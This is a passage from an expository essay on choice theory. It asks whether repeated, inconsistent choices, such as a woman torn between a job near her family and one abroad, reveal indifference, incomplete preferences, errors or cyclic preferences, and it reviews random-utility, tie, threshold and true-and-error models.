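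Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose counting a violation only if the person chooses one option more than half the time before the cut and the other more than half the time after it. They prove that neither independent errors nor changing tastes of the Gul and Pesendorfer kind can produce this pattern in someone who follows expected utility theory. An earlier survey found evidence consistent with the effect in 78% of 143 studies. By the stricter test, 41% show the effect and 7% show its reverse. The result depends on assuming that people prefer the option they choose more than half the time, which is natural if they have a preference to begin with.

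### What the model assumes

A random-utility model has no state in which the woman is undecided. Each sum U is a number, so in the model she has a complete ranking on every occasion, even if it lasts only as long as it takes to answer. A good fit to her ten answers doesn't show that she had a ranking each time, because the model assumes she did.

A random-utility model can also fit choices well when nobody has a ranking. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) gives an example with three dishes. Half of a population ranks chicken first, steak second and frogs' legs last, and the other half ranks steak first, chicken second and frogs' legs last. Chicken and steak each get half the orders when both are on the menu, and nobody orders frogs' legs unless there is nothing else.

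Now imagine a different population in which half the members choose chicken over steak, but switch to steak when frogs' legs are added to the menu. The other half choose steak over chicken, but switch to chicken. No ranking can explain either pattern, because an unwanted third dish reverses the choice between the other two. Yet the switches cancel out, so the restaurant's totals are the same as before.

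The cancellation has to be exact in this example. If 51% of orders favour chicken on both menus where it competes with steak, at least 2% of the diners must have the first ranking. More generally, Caliari and Petri prove that a population without any rankings can reproduce a random-utility model only if the preferences in the model are sufficiently uncorrelated. A weaker result covers far more cases. For any logit model, some share of the population could be choosing without a ranking and the totals would be the same. The same calculation applies if the choosers are one person on different days.

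The model also rules out exact ties when she chooses. Probit and logit use continuous distributions, so the probability that the two sums are exactly equal is zero. Even if the fixed utilities v(H) and v(A) are equal, she strictly favours one job at each interview and is indifferent only on average.

If F(0) = ½ and F is strictly increasing, a choice frequency of 50% implies that v(H) = v(A). Analysts who use logit will therefore take her five-five split to mean that the jobs are equally good for her, and predict that a $100 raise abroad would increase her probability of leaving to 52.5%. They could check this prediction in principle, but they would need about 3,000 answers from her to have a good chance of telling 52.5% from 50%.

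Another limitation is that analysts can't estimate the slope μ separately from the value difference v(H) − v(A), because the logit formula contains only their product. A difference of 2 with a slope of 1 gives the same 88% as a difference of 1 with a slope of 2. Analysts usually set μ to 1, and the Transport and Mobility Laboratory slides warn students that "not identifiable" doesn't mean "not existing". Analysts can still recover ratios, such as how many dollars make up for an extra hour's distance from her family, because μ cancels out.

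Measuring utility in dollars, as in the calibration above, fixes the unit but still requires the noise to be the same for every pair. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, Thurstone showed that when the noise varies, equal percentages can correspond to unequal distances. He imagined three specimens, A, B and C, where the spread of judgments about each was one and a half times as large as for the one before. People judge B better than A 71% of the time and C better than B 71% of the time, but the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B.

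Thurstone later wrote in *The Measurement of Value* (1959) that the spread had proved useful for describing the "subjective ambiguity or stability" of each item. This gives the model a rough way to represent hard comparisons. If the woman finds life abroad difficult to evaluate, σ(A) is large, and her choices between H and A will respond only weakly to changes in salary. An extra $10,000 abroad might shift her choices only as much as an extra $1,000 would between two jobs in the same city. But the model still assigns H and A a definite difference in v, and if she chooses each half the time, that difference is zero however large the spread. Someone torn between powerful reasons and someone with no reason either way could both choose this way, and the model would assign the two options equal value in both cases.

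### Ties and thresholds

Some extensions let people give a third answer. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper modified the Bradley-Terry model so that a person reports a tie whenever the two sums are within some threshold η of each other. If d stands for μ(v(H) − v(A)), the probabilities are

P(home) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − η))) and P(abroad) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + η)),

and the remaining probability goes to "tie". With the earlier slope and a threshold of about $1,100, the woman would call two equally good jobs a tie half the time and name each of them a quarter of the time. If H were $2,000 better, she would answer "home" 71% of the time, "abroad" 4% and "tie" 25%.

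Roger Davidson's 1970 model gives the tie its own strength, ν√(w(H)w(A)), and applies Luce's rule to all three answers. If ν is 2, equally good jobs again produce ties half the time, but a $2,000 advantage for H now gives 53% "home", 7% "abroad" and 39% "tie". The ratio of "home" to "abroad" answers is about 7 to 1, the same as it would be without ties. In Rao and Kupper's model it rises to more than 16 to 1, because the threshold turns a larger share of "abroad" answers than "home" answers into ties.

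In both models, ties are most common when the fixed utilities are equal and become rarer as the difference between them grows. So if she often gives the third answer about H and A, an analyst using either model will infer that the jobs are close in value, even though she may have meant that she couldn't compare them.

A threshold can also be part of the preference itself. Luce suggested in 1956 that people notice a difference in utility only if it exceeds some amount δ. Suppose δ corresponds to a $1,000 difference in salary, and three otherwise identical jobs pay $50,000, $50,600 and $51,200. Someone with this threshold can't tell the first from the second or the second from the third, but prefers the third to the first. Two options can therefore be too close to tell apart without being equal in value. If each of those pairs were equal, the first and third jobs would be equal too.

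Ok and Tserenjigmid turn this into an incomplete preference. They count a person as indifferent between two options only if the person can't tell them apart and any third option that the person can't tell apart from one is also too close to tell apart from the other. The jobs at $50,000 and $50,600 fail this test because the person can't tell $51,200 apart from the second but can tell it apart from the first, so the pair is unranked. They also show that some well-known models of random choice lead to preferences of exactly this form, including a version of Luce's model in which people never pick an option when a sufficiently better one is available.

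But a threshold leaves options unranked only when they are close together on a single scale, which limits how well it can represent a conflict between family and career. Suppose the woman can't rank H against A, and the employer abroad offers a noticeable raise, so that A+ is more than δ above A. She may still be unable to rank H against A+ if H lies between them. But a second noticeable raise puts the job abroad more than 2δ above A. Since H is at most δ above A, the job abroad is now more than δ above H, and she must prefer it.

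The two admissible functions allow a pattern that no choice of δ can reproduce on one scale. In the earlier table, the job abroad starts with a pay score of 9, which could rise to 10, 11, 12 and 13 without both functions ranking the job above H. She would prefer each new offer to the one before, yet remain unable to rank any of them against staying near her family. If δ is small enough for her to notice each raise, the second raise is already enough to make her prefer the job abroad to H. If δ is large enough to keep the job abroad and H unranked throughout, she can no longer tell a job from the same job with a raise.

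## Can choice frequencies separate indeterminacy from error?

The woman's five-five split between the job near her family (H) and the job abroad (A) fits indifference, an incomplete preference and frequent error equally well. Her choices from other menus may help distinguish these explanations, which predict different choices when the interviewer adds a third job or improves one of the two. Ok and Tserenjigmid develop formal tests based on this idea, asking which choice frequencies could come from someone with a fixed preference who varies her answers only when that preference does not determine her choice.

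### Patterns that fit indifference or incompleteness

Ok and Tserenjigmid call choices "induced by indifference" if there is a complete, transitive preference such that, for every menu S,

P(x, S) > 0 if and only if x is a maximum in S.

She sometimes picks each maximum option, meaning one that is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and never picks anything else. They call choices "induced by lack of strict preference" if, for some transitive but possibly incomplete preference, she sometimes picks each maximal option, meaning one that nothing else on the menu beats, and never picks anything else.

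They illustrate the definitions with three examples, which are easy to restate as choices between jobs. In example (a), the third job, Z, is badly paid and far from her family. She chooses H and A equally often, whether or not Z is available, and never chooses Z. This fits indifference between H and A, which is also the natural reading.

Example (b) is the same except that she picks H over A 99% of the time. Her choices still fit the definition of indifference, because she sometimes picks A. Ok and Tserenjigmid find it more plausible that she prefers H and that her rare choices of A come from mistakes or changing moods.

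In example (c), the jobs are H, A and A+, where A is the job abroad and A+ is the same job with a small raise. She splits evenly between H and A and between H and A+, but always takes A+ over A. When all three are available, she splits evenly between H and A+. By the small-improvement argument, indifference can't produce this pattern. A more reasonable reading is that she can't rank H against either version of the job abroad but is sure she wants the raise.

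Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that choices fit indifference exactly when they satisfy two conditions:

1. If she sometimes picks a job from a menu, she sometimes picks it from every smaller menu that contains it.
2. If she sometimes picks job x over job y, and sometimes picks y from a menu that also contains x, then she sometimes picks x from that menu.

Example (c) breaks condition 2. She sometimes picks A over H, and sometimes picks H from the menu of three, but never picks A from that menu. A weaker version of condition 2 is enough for lack of strict preference. It says that if she sometimes picks x over each job she ever takes from the menu, she must sometimes pick x from that menu. Example (c) satisfies this version because she never picks A over A+.

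If an explanation is correct, the choices will pass its test, but they can also pass when it is incorrect. These tests depend only on whether a frequency is zero, so 1% counts the same as 50%. In a logit model every frequency is above zero, so a woman whose choices follow the model would count as indifferent between all jobs, even if she takes the better-paid of two jobs 99.3% of the time. Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge this and suggest that "possibly induced by indifference" might be a better name.

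The tests are harder to apply to real records, because a finite record can't show that a probability is zero. If she takes a job 5% of the time, she has a 60% chance of never taking it in ten trials. Slips can also change the result. Suppose her choices follow example (c), except that she once ticks the wrong box and picks A over A+. She now sometimes picks A over each of the other jobs but never picks it from the menu of three, so her choices fit neither indifference nor an incomplete preference. If she also picks A by mistake once from the menu of three, every frequency is above zero, and her choices look like indifference among all the jobs rather than indecision.

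### Comparing both jobs with a third

Even without slips, a person who sometimes picks H and sometimes A could be indifferent between them or unable to rank them. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that her other choices can reveal which. Their method relies on the fact that options of exactly equal value should be interchangeable. It counts her as indifferent between x and y only if she prefers neither to the other and, for every other option z,

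- she prefers x to z if and only if she prefers y to z, and
- she prefers z to x if and only if she prefers z to y.

If she prefers neither option and the two fail this test, the method counts her as indecisive. To apply the method to frequencies, Ok and Tserenjigmid say she prefers one option to another when she always picks it from the pair. In example (a), she always picks H over Z and A over Z, so she counts as indifferent between H and A. In example (c), she always picks A+ over A but picks it over H only half the time, so she counts as indecisive about H and A.

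The result depends on which other options the interviewer offers. If the interviewer had never offered A+ or anything similar, H and A might have had the same record against every other job, and the method would have counted her as indifferent. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) points out that requiring interchangeable options to count as indifferent adds no restriction if the aim is only to explain a person's choices, since any choices that an incomplete preference can explain are also compatible with one that meets the requirement. So when H and A are interchangeable, her choices leave open whether she is indifferent, and the definition simply counts her as indifferent. When they aren't interchangeable, her choices rule out exact equality, as long as she makes no mistakes.

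### Errors that look like indecision

If she does make mistakes, the method can count her as indecisive even if she has a complete ranking. One of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples shows how. Suppose three jobs are worth $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 more to her than her current one, and each time she chooses, she independently overrates or underrates each job by $700, with equal probability. She picks the worst job over the middle one a quarter of the time, when she overrates the worst ($1,700) and underrates the middle ($1,300). She likewise picks the middle job over the best a quarter of the time. But she never picks the worst over the best, because she never values the worst above $1,700 or the best below $2,300.

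She prefers the middle job to the worst one but sometimes misjudges it. The method counts her as indecisive between the two because she chooses them over the best job at different rates.

Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that this happens generally. In a random-utility model that adds a random error to each fixed utility, her choices are always consistent with a lack of strict preference if all the errors come from the same finite set and every combination of them is possible. In the corresponding preference, the threshold for ranking one option above another is the gap between the largest and smallest possible errors. That gap is $1,400 in the example, so only the ranking of the best job over the worst remains. In logit and probit models the errors have no limit, so no difference in utility is large enough and she counts as indifferent between all the jobs.

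If the errors are also independent and have the same distribution for every option, the frequencies fit a complete preference too. Ok and Tserenjigmid read this as experimentation in which she tries worse options less often. On that reading, she ranks all three jobs in order of their fixed utility. The same frequencies therefore fit both preferences, and the interviewer can't tell from them whether she ranks every pair or leaves two of the three unranked.

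### A compromise job

Frequencies are better at separating an incomplete preference from changing tastes. Suppose the woman has the two admissible utility functions from earlier, one that counts family double and one that counts pay double. Suppose also that a compromise job, M, scores 6 for family and 6 for pay.

| Job | Family counted double | Pay counted double |
|---|---|---|
| H | 20 | 16 |
| M | 18 | 18 |
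| A | 15 | 21 |

If she follows one of these functions on some days and the other on the rest, she will sometimes choose M over H and sometimes M over A. But she will never choose M when all three are available, because either H or A is better each day. If she instead has an incomplete preference and picks freely among jobs that no other available job beats on both functions, she will sometimes choose M from the three, since neither H nor A beats it on both. Ok and Tserenjigmid use an example with this structure to show that some random-utility models don't fit lack of strict preference.

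This comparison relies on their definition's requirement that she pick every unbeaten option at least occasionally, which having an incomplete preference doesn't imply. If she dislikes settling hard choices by compromise and always picks one of the extremes, her choices will look like those of someone with changing tastes.

Changing tastes also don't have to be reasonable. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) describes a hypothetical politician who tosses a coin before giving each opinion to decide whether to speak as a committed Republican or as a socialist. A random-utility model fits this behaviour perfectly, but most people would call it inconsistent.

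### The small-improvement test with frequencies

So far, the tests have used only whether she picks a job always, sometimes or never. How often she picks it should contain more information. Suppose she picks H over A 50% of the time, and the employer near her family then raises the salary by $2,000. The next table gives the percentage of times she would pick the improved job, H+, over A under several assumptions, for this raise and for larger ones. These percentages are illustrative calculations, not experimental results. The logit slopes are per $1,000.

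| Raise | Logit, slope 1 | Logit, slope 0.25 | Logit, slope 0.1 | Draws a utility function | Flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 88 | 62 | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| $5,000 | 99 | 78 | 62 | 75 | 50 |
| $8,000 | 100 | 88 | 69 | 90 | 50 |
| $12,000 | 100 | 95 | 77 | 100 | 100 |

The slope of 1 was estimated earlier from similar jobs in the same city. The lower slopes represent harder comparisons, where the same raise has less effect on her choices.

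In the last two columns, she has many admissible utility functions. Before the raise, the value of H minus the value of A is spread evenly across them from −$10,000 to +$10,000. A $2,000 raise shifts that range to between −$8,000 and +$12,000. If she draws one function at random for each choice, she picks H+ 60% of the time, because three-fifths of the new range is above zero. If she instead flips a coin whenever the functions disagree, a raise makes no difference unless it exceeds $10,000, at which point every function favours H+. Someone who was exactly indifferent and made no mistakes would take H+ every time after any raise.

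With 50 repetitions, the standard error of a frequency near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell 88% from the other figures in the top row, but not to tell 50%, 55%, 60% and 62% from each other. The interviewer would need about 200 answers to have a good chance of distinguishing 60% from 50%, and nearly 800 to distinguish 55% from 50%. These calculations assume that each answer is independent of the last, which is unlikely when someone has heard the same question hundreds of times.

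Larger raises help identify the coin-flipper, whose choices still haven't moved after an $8,000 raise. At that point, 50 answers would probably be enough. But an analyst who is free to choose the logit model's slope can make its choice frequencies almost match those of the woman who draws a utility function. With a slope of 0.25, they stay within five points of hers at every raise in the table. The logit model could describe someone who has a complete ranking and makes errors, whereas the values of the woman who draws a utility function leave the choice open.

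### How noise varies with difficulty

The test would be more decisive if the interviewer knew the slope from other evidence. The slope estimated from her choices between jobs in one city would help only if it were the same when she compared her family with a career abroad, and there is no reason to expect that.

He and Natenzon (2024), in *Moderate Utility*, study a class of models that allow for this. The probability of picking x over y is

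P(x, {x, y}) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)),

where F is an increasing function and d measures how different the options are. If F is the logit curve, a utility difference of 2 gives 88% when the options are 1 unit apart and 55% when they are 10 units apart. The class includes several standard models, among them versions of probit in which the random terms are correlated.

The measure d must behave like a distance, so the route from one option to another through a third can't be shorter than the direct route. This limits what an analyst can attribute to difficulty. If H and H+ are 1 unit apart and H and A are 10 units apart, then H+ and A must be between 9 and 11 units apart. So after the $2,000 raise, she should pick H+ between 54.5% and 55.5% of the time.

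However, the interviewer first has to find out how far apart H and A are. The original even split doesn't help, because two options with equal utility produce an even split however far apart they are.

He and Natenzon prove that the only testable implication of their class of models is that choice probabilities are moderately transitive. Roughly, if she picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, she should pick x over z at least as often as the smaller of those two frequencies. She takes H+ over H almost always, and H over A half the time, so the condition requires only that she take H+ over A at least half the time. Every figure in the table meets this condition. After the raise, the formula implies a figure slightly above the coin-flipper's exact 50%. But if H+ and A are 100 units apart, that figure is 50.5%, and no realistic number of answers would reveal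 the difference.

Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model, from 1972, shows how closely the two explanations can coincide. Each option has a set of weighted aspects. The person picks an aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, eliminates every option without it, and repeats this with the remaining aspects. Suppose H has the aspect "near family" and A has "high pay", each with a weight of 10. A+ has "high pay" and "bonus", which has a weight of 0.1. The woman picks H over A 50% of the time and H over A+ 49.8% of the time (10/20.1). She always picks A+ over A, because A has no aspect that A+ lacks.

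This is one of the models in He and Natenzon's class. If a job's utility is the total weight of its aspects, and the distance between two jobs is the total weight of the aspects that only one of them has, the probability of picking x over y is ½ + ½(u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y). On this description she has a complete ranking, in which H and A are equal and A+ is slightly better than both.

Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that elimination by aspects also fits a lack of strict preference. On their description, she prefers one job to another only if it has all of the other's aspects and at least one more, so she prefers A+ to A and can't rank H against either. The two descriptions differ on whether A+ is better for her than H, but they imply the same choice frequencies for every pair.

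### How people break a deadlock

Adeney (2026) notes in *Motivating Mixtures* that an incomplete preference does not predict what a person will choose when their utility functions disagree. An analyst might add the assumption that the person flips a coin or draws one of the functions to decide, but many other assumptions are possible.

Some of these assumptions would lead the interviewer to the wrong conclusion. If the woman always settles hard choices by staying near her family, she will pick H every time and appear to have a strict preference for it. If she settles them by averaging her utility functions, and the average rates H and A equally, she will take H+ after the smallest raise, just as someone exactly indifferent would. A strong response to a small improvement therefore doesn't show that her values ranked the jobs beforehand. She may also have a clear preference but not respond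 because she didn't notice the raise, so the absence of a response doesn't show that her values left the jobs unranked.

The test can still rule out particular combinations of assumptions. Suppose she always takes H+ over H, but over hundreds of trials picks A half the time when it is paired with either one. Then she can't be both error-free and indifferent between H and A. Her choices also rule out a logit model with the same slope for every pair. To conclude that her values are indeterminate, the interviewer also needs evidence about how hard she finds the comparison and what she does when she is stuck.

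### Two rules for advising her

If an adviser has to recommend a job without this evidence, how they treat inconsistent choices matters a great deal. Suppose the woman picks H over A in 70 out of 100 choices. She also picks H over Z, the badly paid job far from her family, all 100 times, and A over Z all 100 times.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the ranking that comes closest to a person's choices, meaning the one that requires the fewest swaps. To find a ranking's number of swaps, they count the available options that rank above the one she took in each choice, then add up the counts. The ranking H, A, Z requires 30 swaps, one for each time she took A over H. The ranking A, H, Z requires 70, and any ranking that puts Z above H or A requires more than 100. Their rule therefore ranks H above A.

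Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use a stricter standard. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. By this rule, H and A both rank above Z, but neither ranks above the other. An adviser who follows the minimal-swaps rule would recommend H, while one who follows Bernheim and Rangel would tell her only to avoid Z.

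Apesteguia and Ballester count swaps because people make mistakes, through inattention, miscalculation or difficulty in carrying out a choice, and a good rule should find the preference behind them. They prove that theirs does so whenever a person chooses the better of any two options more often than the worse one, counting all the menus that contain both. Any ranking other than her true one must put two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Reversing them affects the count only for choices where both were available and she took one of them. Since she takes the better one more often, the reversal reduces the number of swaps, or at least doesn't increase it. Repeating this step eventually leads to her true ranking, so no other ranking has fewer swaps. If the data include every menu, every other ranking has more.

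The condition holds for random-utility models with independent, identically distributed errors and for tremble models in which people pick their best option more than half the time. It can fail when people overlook options. If the woman often forgets about the job abroad, she might pick H 70% of the time even though she prefers A. Apesteguia and Ballester propose a modified index for such cases. They also advise trusting the ranking less as the number of swaps rises.

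Bernheim and Rangel think that choices should guide welfare judgments directly, without an attempt to recover a preference behind them, and that an analyst should accept whatever ambiguity remains when choices conflict. An important advantage of their rule is that it never overrules a choice, meaning that it never implies a person could have done better than the option she took. They prove that it is also the most informative rule with this property. If a rule ranks H above A although she once chose A with H available, it implies that she chose wrongly that time. A rule that never overrules her can therefore rank H above A only if she never made such a choice. Their ranking also can't contain cycles, provided that the data cover every finite menu.

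The two rules can even rank x and z in opposite orders. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, 98% of the data, say, is choices of x over y and of y over z, in equal numbers. In the remaining 2%, the person chooses z over x half the time and y from all three the other half. The minimal-swaps ranking is x, y, z, which treats the rare choices as mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel's rule puts z above x, because the person never picked x when z was available. The adviser would be relying on 1% of the data for that comparison, but that 1% is the only part in which the person chose directly between x and z.

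Each rule works well if the explanation it assumes for the inconsistency is correct. Suppose the woman counts family double on 70% of days and pay double on the rest. Bernheim and Rangel show that, when choices maximise a different utility function under each condition and every menu appears under every condition, their rule ranks one option above another exactly when all the functions do. Their rule would then recover her incomplete preference, while the minimal-swaps rule would treat 30 legitimate choices as mistakes. If she instead prefers H and chose A by mistake 30 times, the minimal-swaps rule gets her preference right and Bernheim and Rangel's rule fails to give useful advice. It would fail in the same way if she had made only one mistake in a thousand choices.

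Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude choices that are a poor guide to a person's welfare, if they can justify the exclusion. If the interviewer found that the woman had used the wrong exchange rate in all 30 choices of A, the adviser could set those choices aside and rank H above A. But the interviewer's finding is evidence about how she made the choices, which the frequencies don't contain.

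Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) object that the minimal-swaps approach doesn't allow for indifference or incomparability. If the woman had split evenly between H and A, ranking either one first would require 50 swaps, and she would appear less rational than someone who goes against her own preference 30 times in 100. Apesteguia and Ballester describe an extension that allows for indifference, but indifference would again be the wrong description of someone who can't rank the jobs.

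Ok and Tserenjigmid adopt a middle course from Peter Fishburn's 1978 work. They treat an option as acceptable if the person picks it at least some fraction λ as often as her most frequent choice from the same menu. If λ is 0.1, both jobs are acceptable in the 70–30 case, where she picks A 43% as often as H, but only H is acceptable in example (b), where she picks H 99% of the time. If λ is 0.5, only H is acceptable in either case. Ok and Tserenjigmid see no general reason to prefer one value of λ, so they compare people across all values. An adviser who has to recommend a job needs to choose one, which means deciding how often a person must pick an option before it stops looking like a mistake.

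## What do circular choices show?

The interviewer can also check whether the woman's choices between different pairs of jobs are consistent. Choices form a cycle when someone picks x over y, y over z and z over x. No ranking of the three options would lead to all three choices.

Some people may have circular preferences. Suppose a woman is choosing between jobs one, two and three hours from her family, and the more distant jobs pay more. She ignores a one-hour difference and takes the better-paid job, but she thinks two extra hours are too many. So she picks the two-hour job over the one-hour job, the three-hour job over the two-hour job, and the one-hour job over the three-hour job. Tversky suggested in 1969 that some people compare gambles by a rule of this kind, called a lexicographic semiorder. They look at one feature first and turn to the next only if the difference on the first is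 too small to matter.

However, errors, indecision and changing tastes can all produce cycles too, so it matters how often each would do so.

### Cycles in one round of questions

Suppose the interviewer asks about each of the three pairs once. There are eight possible sets of answers, and two of them are cycles. If the woman ranks x above y and y above z, and errs on each pair independently with probability e, then

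- she picks x over y, y over z and z over x with probability e(1 − e)², because this takes one error, and
- she gives the three opposite answers with probability e²(1 − e), because this takes two errors.

If a person has a strict ranking of three options but errs on each pair independently with probability e, her choices form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). With an error rate of 20%, a cycle appears 16% of the time. If she has no ranking and flips a coin for every pair, all eight sets of answers are equally likely and two of them are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time.

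The interviewer can learn more by asking a second round of questions. The next table shows the chance of a cycle in one round and the chance of the same cycle in two consecutive rounds.

| Explanation | Cycle in one round | Same cycle twice |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, 20% errors | 16% | 1.7% |
| Coin flip for every pair | 25% | 3.1% |
| Cyclic preference, 20% errors | 52% | 26% |

If she has one ranking, the chance that she gives the same cycle twice is 0.128² + 0.032², or 1.7%. If her preference is cyclic, she answers all three questions as she means to 51.2% of the time (0.8³). The chance that she does so twice is 0.512², which is nearly all of the 26% chance of repeating a cycle.

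Repeating the questions therefore reveals a stable cyclic preference quickly, but it does little to separate error from indecision. Someone who has a ranking but errs in 20% of answers produces cycles in 16% of rounds, while someone flipping coins produces them in 25%. The interviewer would need about 150 rounds, or 450 answers, to have a good chance of telling these two rates apart, even if the error rate were known. The difference between the rates shrinks to zero as the error rate approaches 50%.

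A low rate of cycles doesn't show that the woman has a ranking either, since coin flips give a consistent set of answers three times out of four. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) make the same point about random choice procedures in general. People who rarely choose in cycles may have stable preferences and make occasional mistakes, or they may be choosing at random.

Cycles that always run in the same direction do little to distinguish indeterminacy from noise. Suppose the woman always takes the job abroad with a small raise (A+) over the same job without it (A), but flips a coin whenever either is paired with the job near home (H). A quarter of her rounds will contain a cycle, always the same one: A+ over A, A over H, and H over A+. Someone who ranks A+ first, A second and H last, but errs on 40% of comparisons with H, would produce the same cycle in 24% of rounds.

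### Majority cycles

With many repetitions, an analyst can look for cycles in the frequencies. Tversky counted a person as preferring x to y if the person picked x at least half the time, and asked whether these majority preferences were transitive. The condition is called weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(x, {x, y}) ≥ ½ and P(y, {y, z}) ≥ ½, then P(x, {x, z}) ≥ ½.

Logit and probit models satisfy it, because in both of them a person picks x at least half the time exactly when its fixed utility is at least as high. A majority cycle is therefore evidence against a fixed utility with errors of that kind, but it isn't evidence against transitive preferences that change. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with a professor who always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. Her rankings depend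 on the day:

- Monday: x, y, z
- Wednesday: y, z, x
- Friday: z, x, y

A person might rank x over y over z on Mondays, y over z over x on Wednesdays, and z over x over y on Fridays. If the three days are equally common, she prefers x to y on two-thirds of them, and likewise y to z and z to x. These majorities form a cycle, although she has a clear ranking every day. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in 1785.

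Regenwetter and colleagues instead use a condition that such a mixture of rankings must meet, the triangle inequality:

P(x, {x, y}) + P(y, {y, z}) − P(x, {x, z}) ≤ 1.

If someone ranks x above y 90% of the time and y above z 90% of the time, both rankings must hold at once at least 80% of the time, so the person must pick x over z at least that often. Someone who picked x over z only 70% of the time would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but break the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1.

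For a stable cyclic preference with error rate e, the left-hand side is (1 − e) + (1 − e) − e, or 2 − 3e. This exceeds 1 whenever e is below a third, so with enough data the test will detect the cycle. But coin flips give 0.5 and a single ranking with 20% errors gives 0.8, so both satisfy the inequality.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky's best-known evidence for cyclic preferences came from five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles had nearly the same chance of winning, so people might compare them by prize but compare the two extremes by chance of winning. He screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, and he reported that several of them violated weak stochastic transitivity.

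In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found that only one of these violations was statistically significant under a correct test. Regenwetter and colleagues then applied the triangle inequalities to Tversky's data. Six of the eight people's choice frequencies broke at least one inequality, but only one person's broke them by more than chance would explain.

They also ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in each of three sets: Tversky's, with prizes adjusted for inflation; a cash set in which every gamble was worth $8.80 on average; and a set with prizes such as films and sandwiches. Including practice and filler questions, each student made 818 choices. One student significantly violated the model in both cash sets, and nobody did in the third. In simulations with the same number of choices, the test rejected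 76.6% of randomly chosen alternatives to the model, so these results are unlikely to be due to a lack of data.

The results count against stable cyclic preferences in these students, but they don't show that the students always had a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues tested for complete rankings because the experiment used forced choices, though they consider it unrealistic to rule out indifference or a lack of preference for such complicated gambles. They warn that someone who picks each option in a pair about half the time can easily produce majority cycles by chance. The economists Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti have since compared violations of transitivity with and without forced choice.

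Conclusions about the same person's choices can depend on the test used. When Ok and Tserenjigmid later pooled Tversky's eight subjects with these 18, they found four people who violated weak stochastic transitivity but whose choices still fitted a random-utility model.

Researchers disagree about whether Tversky's effect replicates. *Risky decision making* reports that several recent studies didn't reproduce his pattern, but Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of his task and report that many individuals violate weak stochastic transitivity in ways their model predicts. Violations in a predicted direction are better evidence of intransitive preferences than a majority cycle alone, since a mixture of rankings gives no particular reason to expect that direction. But a suitable mixture could still produce the same majorities, a possibility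 that *Risky decision making* raises for Tversky's original data.

### Birnbaum's criticism

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agrees that the evidence for cyclic preferences is weak, but argues that the triangle inequality can miss them. Suppose a person answers 100 rounds of questions. In 66 rounds she picks x over y, y over z and z over x, and in the other 34 she gives the opposite answers, so every round is a cycle. But she picks x over y 66% of the time, y over z 66% and x over z 34%, so the total is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98 and she passes the test. The professor, who never has a cyclic preference, produces almost the same frequencies, so the two can be told apart only by looking at the answers within each round.

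Birnbaum prefers a true-and-error model, which assumes that a person's preferences, cyclic or not, stay fixed within a round but may change between rounds, and that the person makes independent errors in reporting them. To estimate the error rate, e, the experimenter asks the same question twice in one round. The answers differ when exactly one of them is an error, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). If they differ 32% of the time, the error rate is 20%.

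Comparing how often a person's choices form cycles with how often they reverse is a simple check for cyclic preferences. If the person has one ranking and the same error rate e for every pair, cycles should appear half as often as reversals, because e(1 − e) is half of 2e(1 − e). With a 20% error rate, a single ranking would produce cycles in 16% of rounds, and a stable cyclic preference would produce them in 52%. The check doesn't identify indecision, because someone who flips a coin for each choice reverses 50% of the time and produces cycles 25% of the time, which is the same ratio.

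The model has no separate category for an undecided person. If the woman flips a coin for each answer, the model will represent her answers as a preference with an error rate close to 50%. If she adopts one of her admissible utility functions for a whole round, it will represent her answers as a new true preference each time. Her values could be indeterminate in either case.

Birnbaum applied the true-and-error model to his study with Roman Gutierrez, in which 327 people chose twice between each pair of five gambles. The gambles were like Tversky's, but with prizes 100 times as large. On one pair, 71 people changed their answer. If the second answer had been independent of the first, about 146 would have done so. The model fitted the repeated answers on all ten pairs, and the assumption of independent choices failed on all ten. The error rates ranged from 4% to 13%. For one set of three gambles,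 Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that only about 1% of people had a truly cyclic preference.

Since people differ in their tastes, answers pooled across people would be dependent even if each person's answers were independent. Birnbaum's evidence about individuals comes from the 18 students tested by Regenwetter and colleagues. For 15 of them, answers from rounds that were further apart agreed less, which suggests that their preferences drifted or they learned during the experiment. Independent draws from a fixed set of rankings wouldn't produce this trend.

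One of those students also showed some evidence of a real cycle. Among four gambles labeled B to E, the student chose C over B 80% of the time, D over C 85%, E over D 90%, and B over E 80%. The whole cycle appeared in 12 of 20 rounds. If preferences were transitive and choices independent, it should appear in at most 31.6% of rounds, and the probability of seeing it in 12 or more of 20 would be below 1%. But there are five ways to choose four gambles from five, so a cycle had several chances to appear by luck, and Birnbaum concludes that the result may or may not be real.

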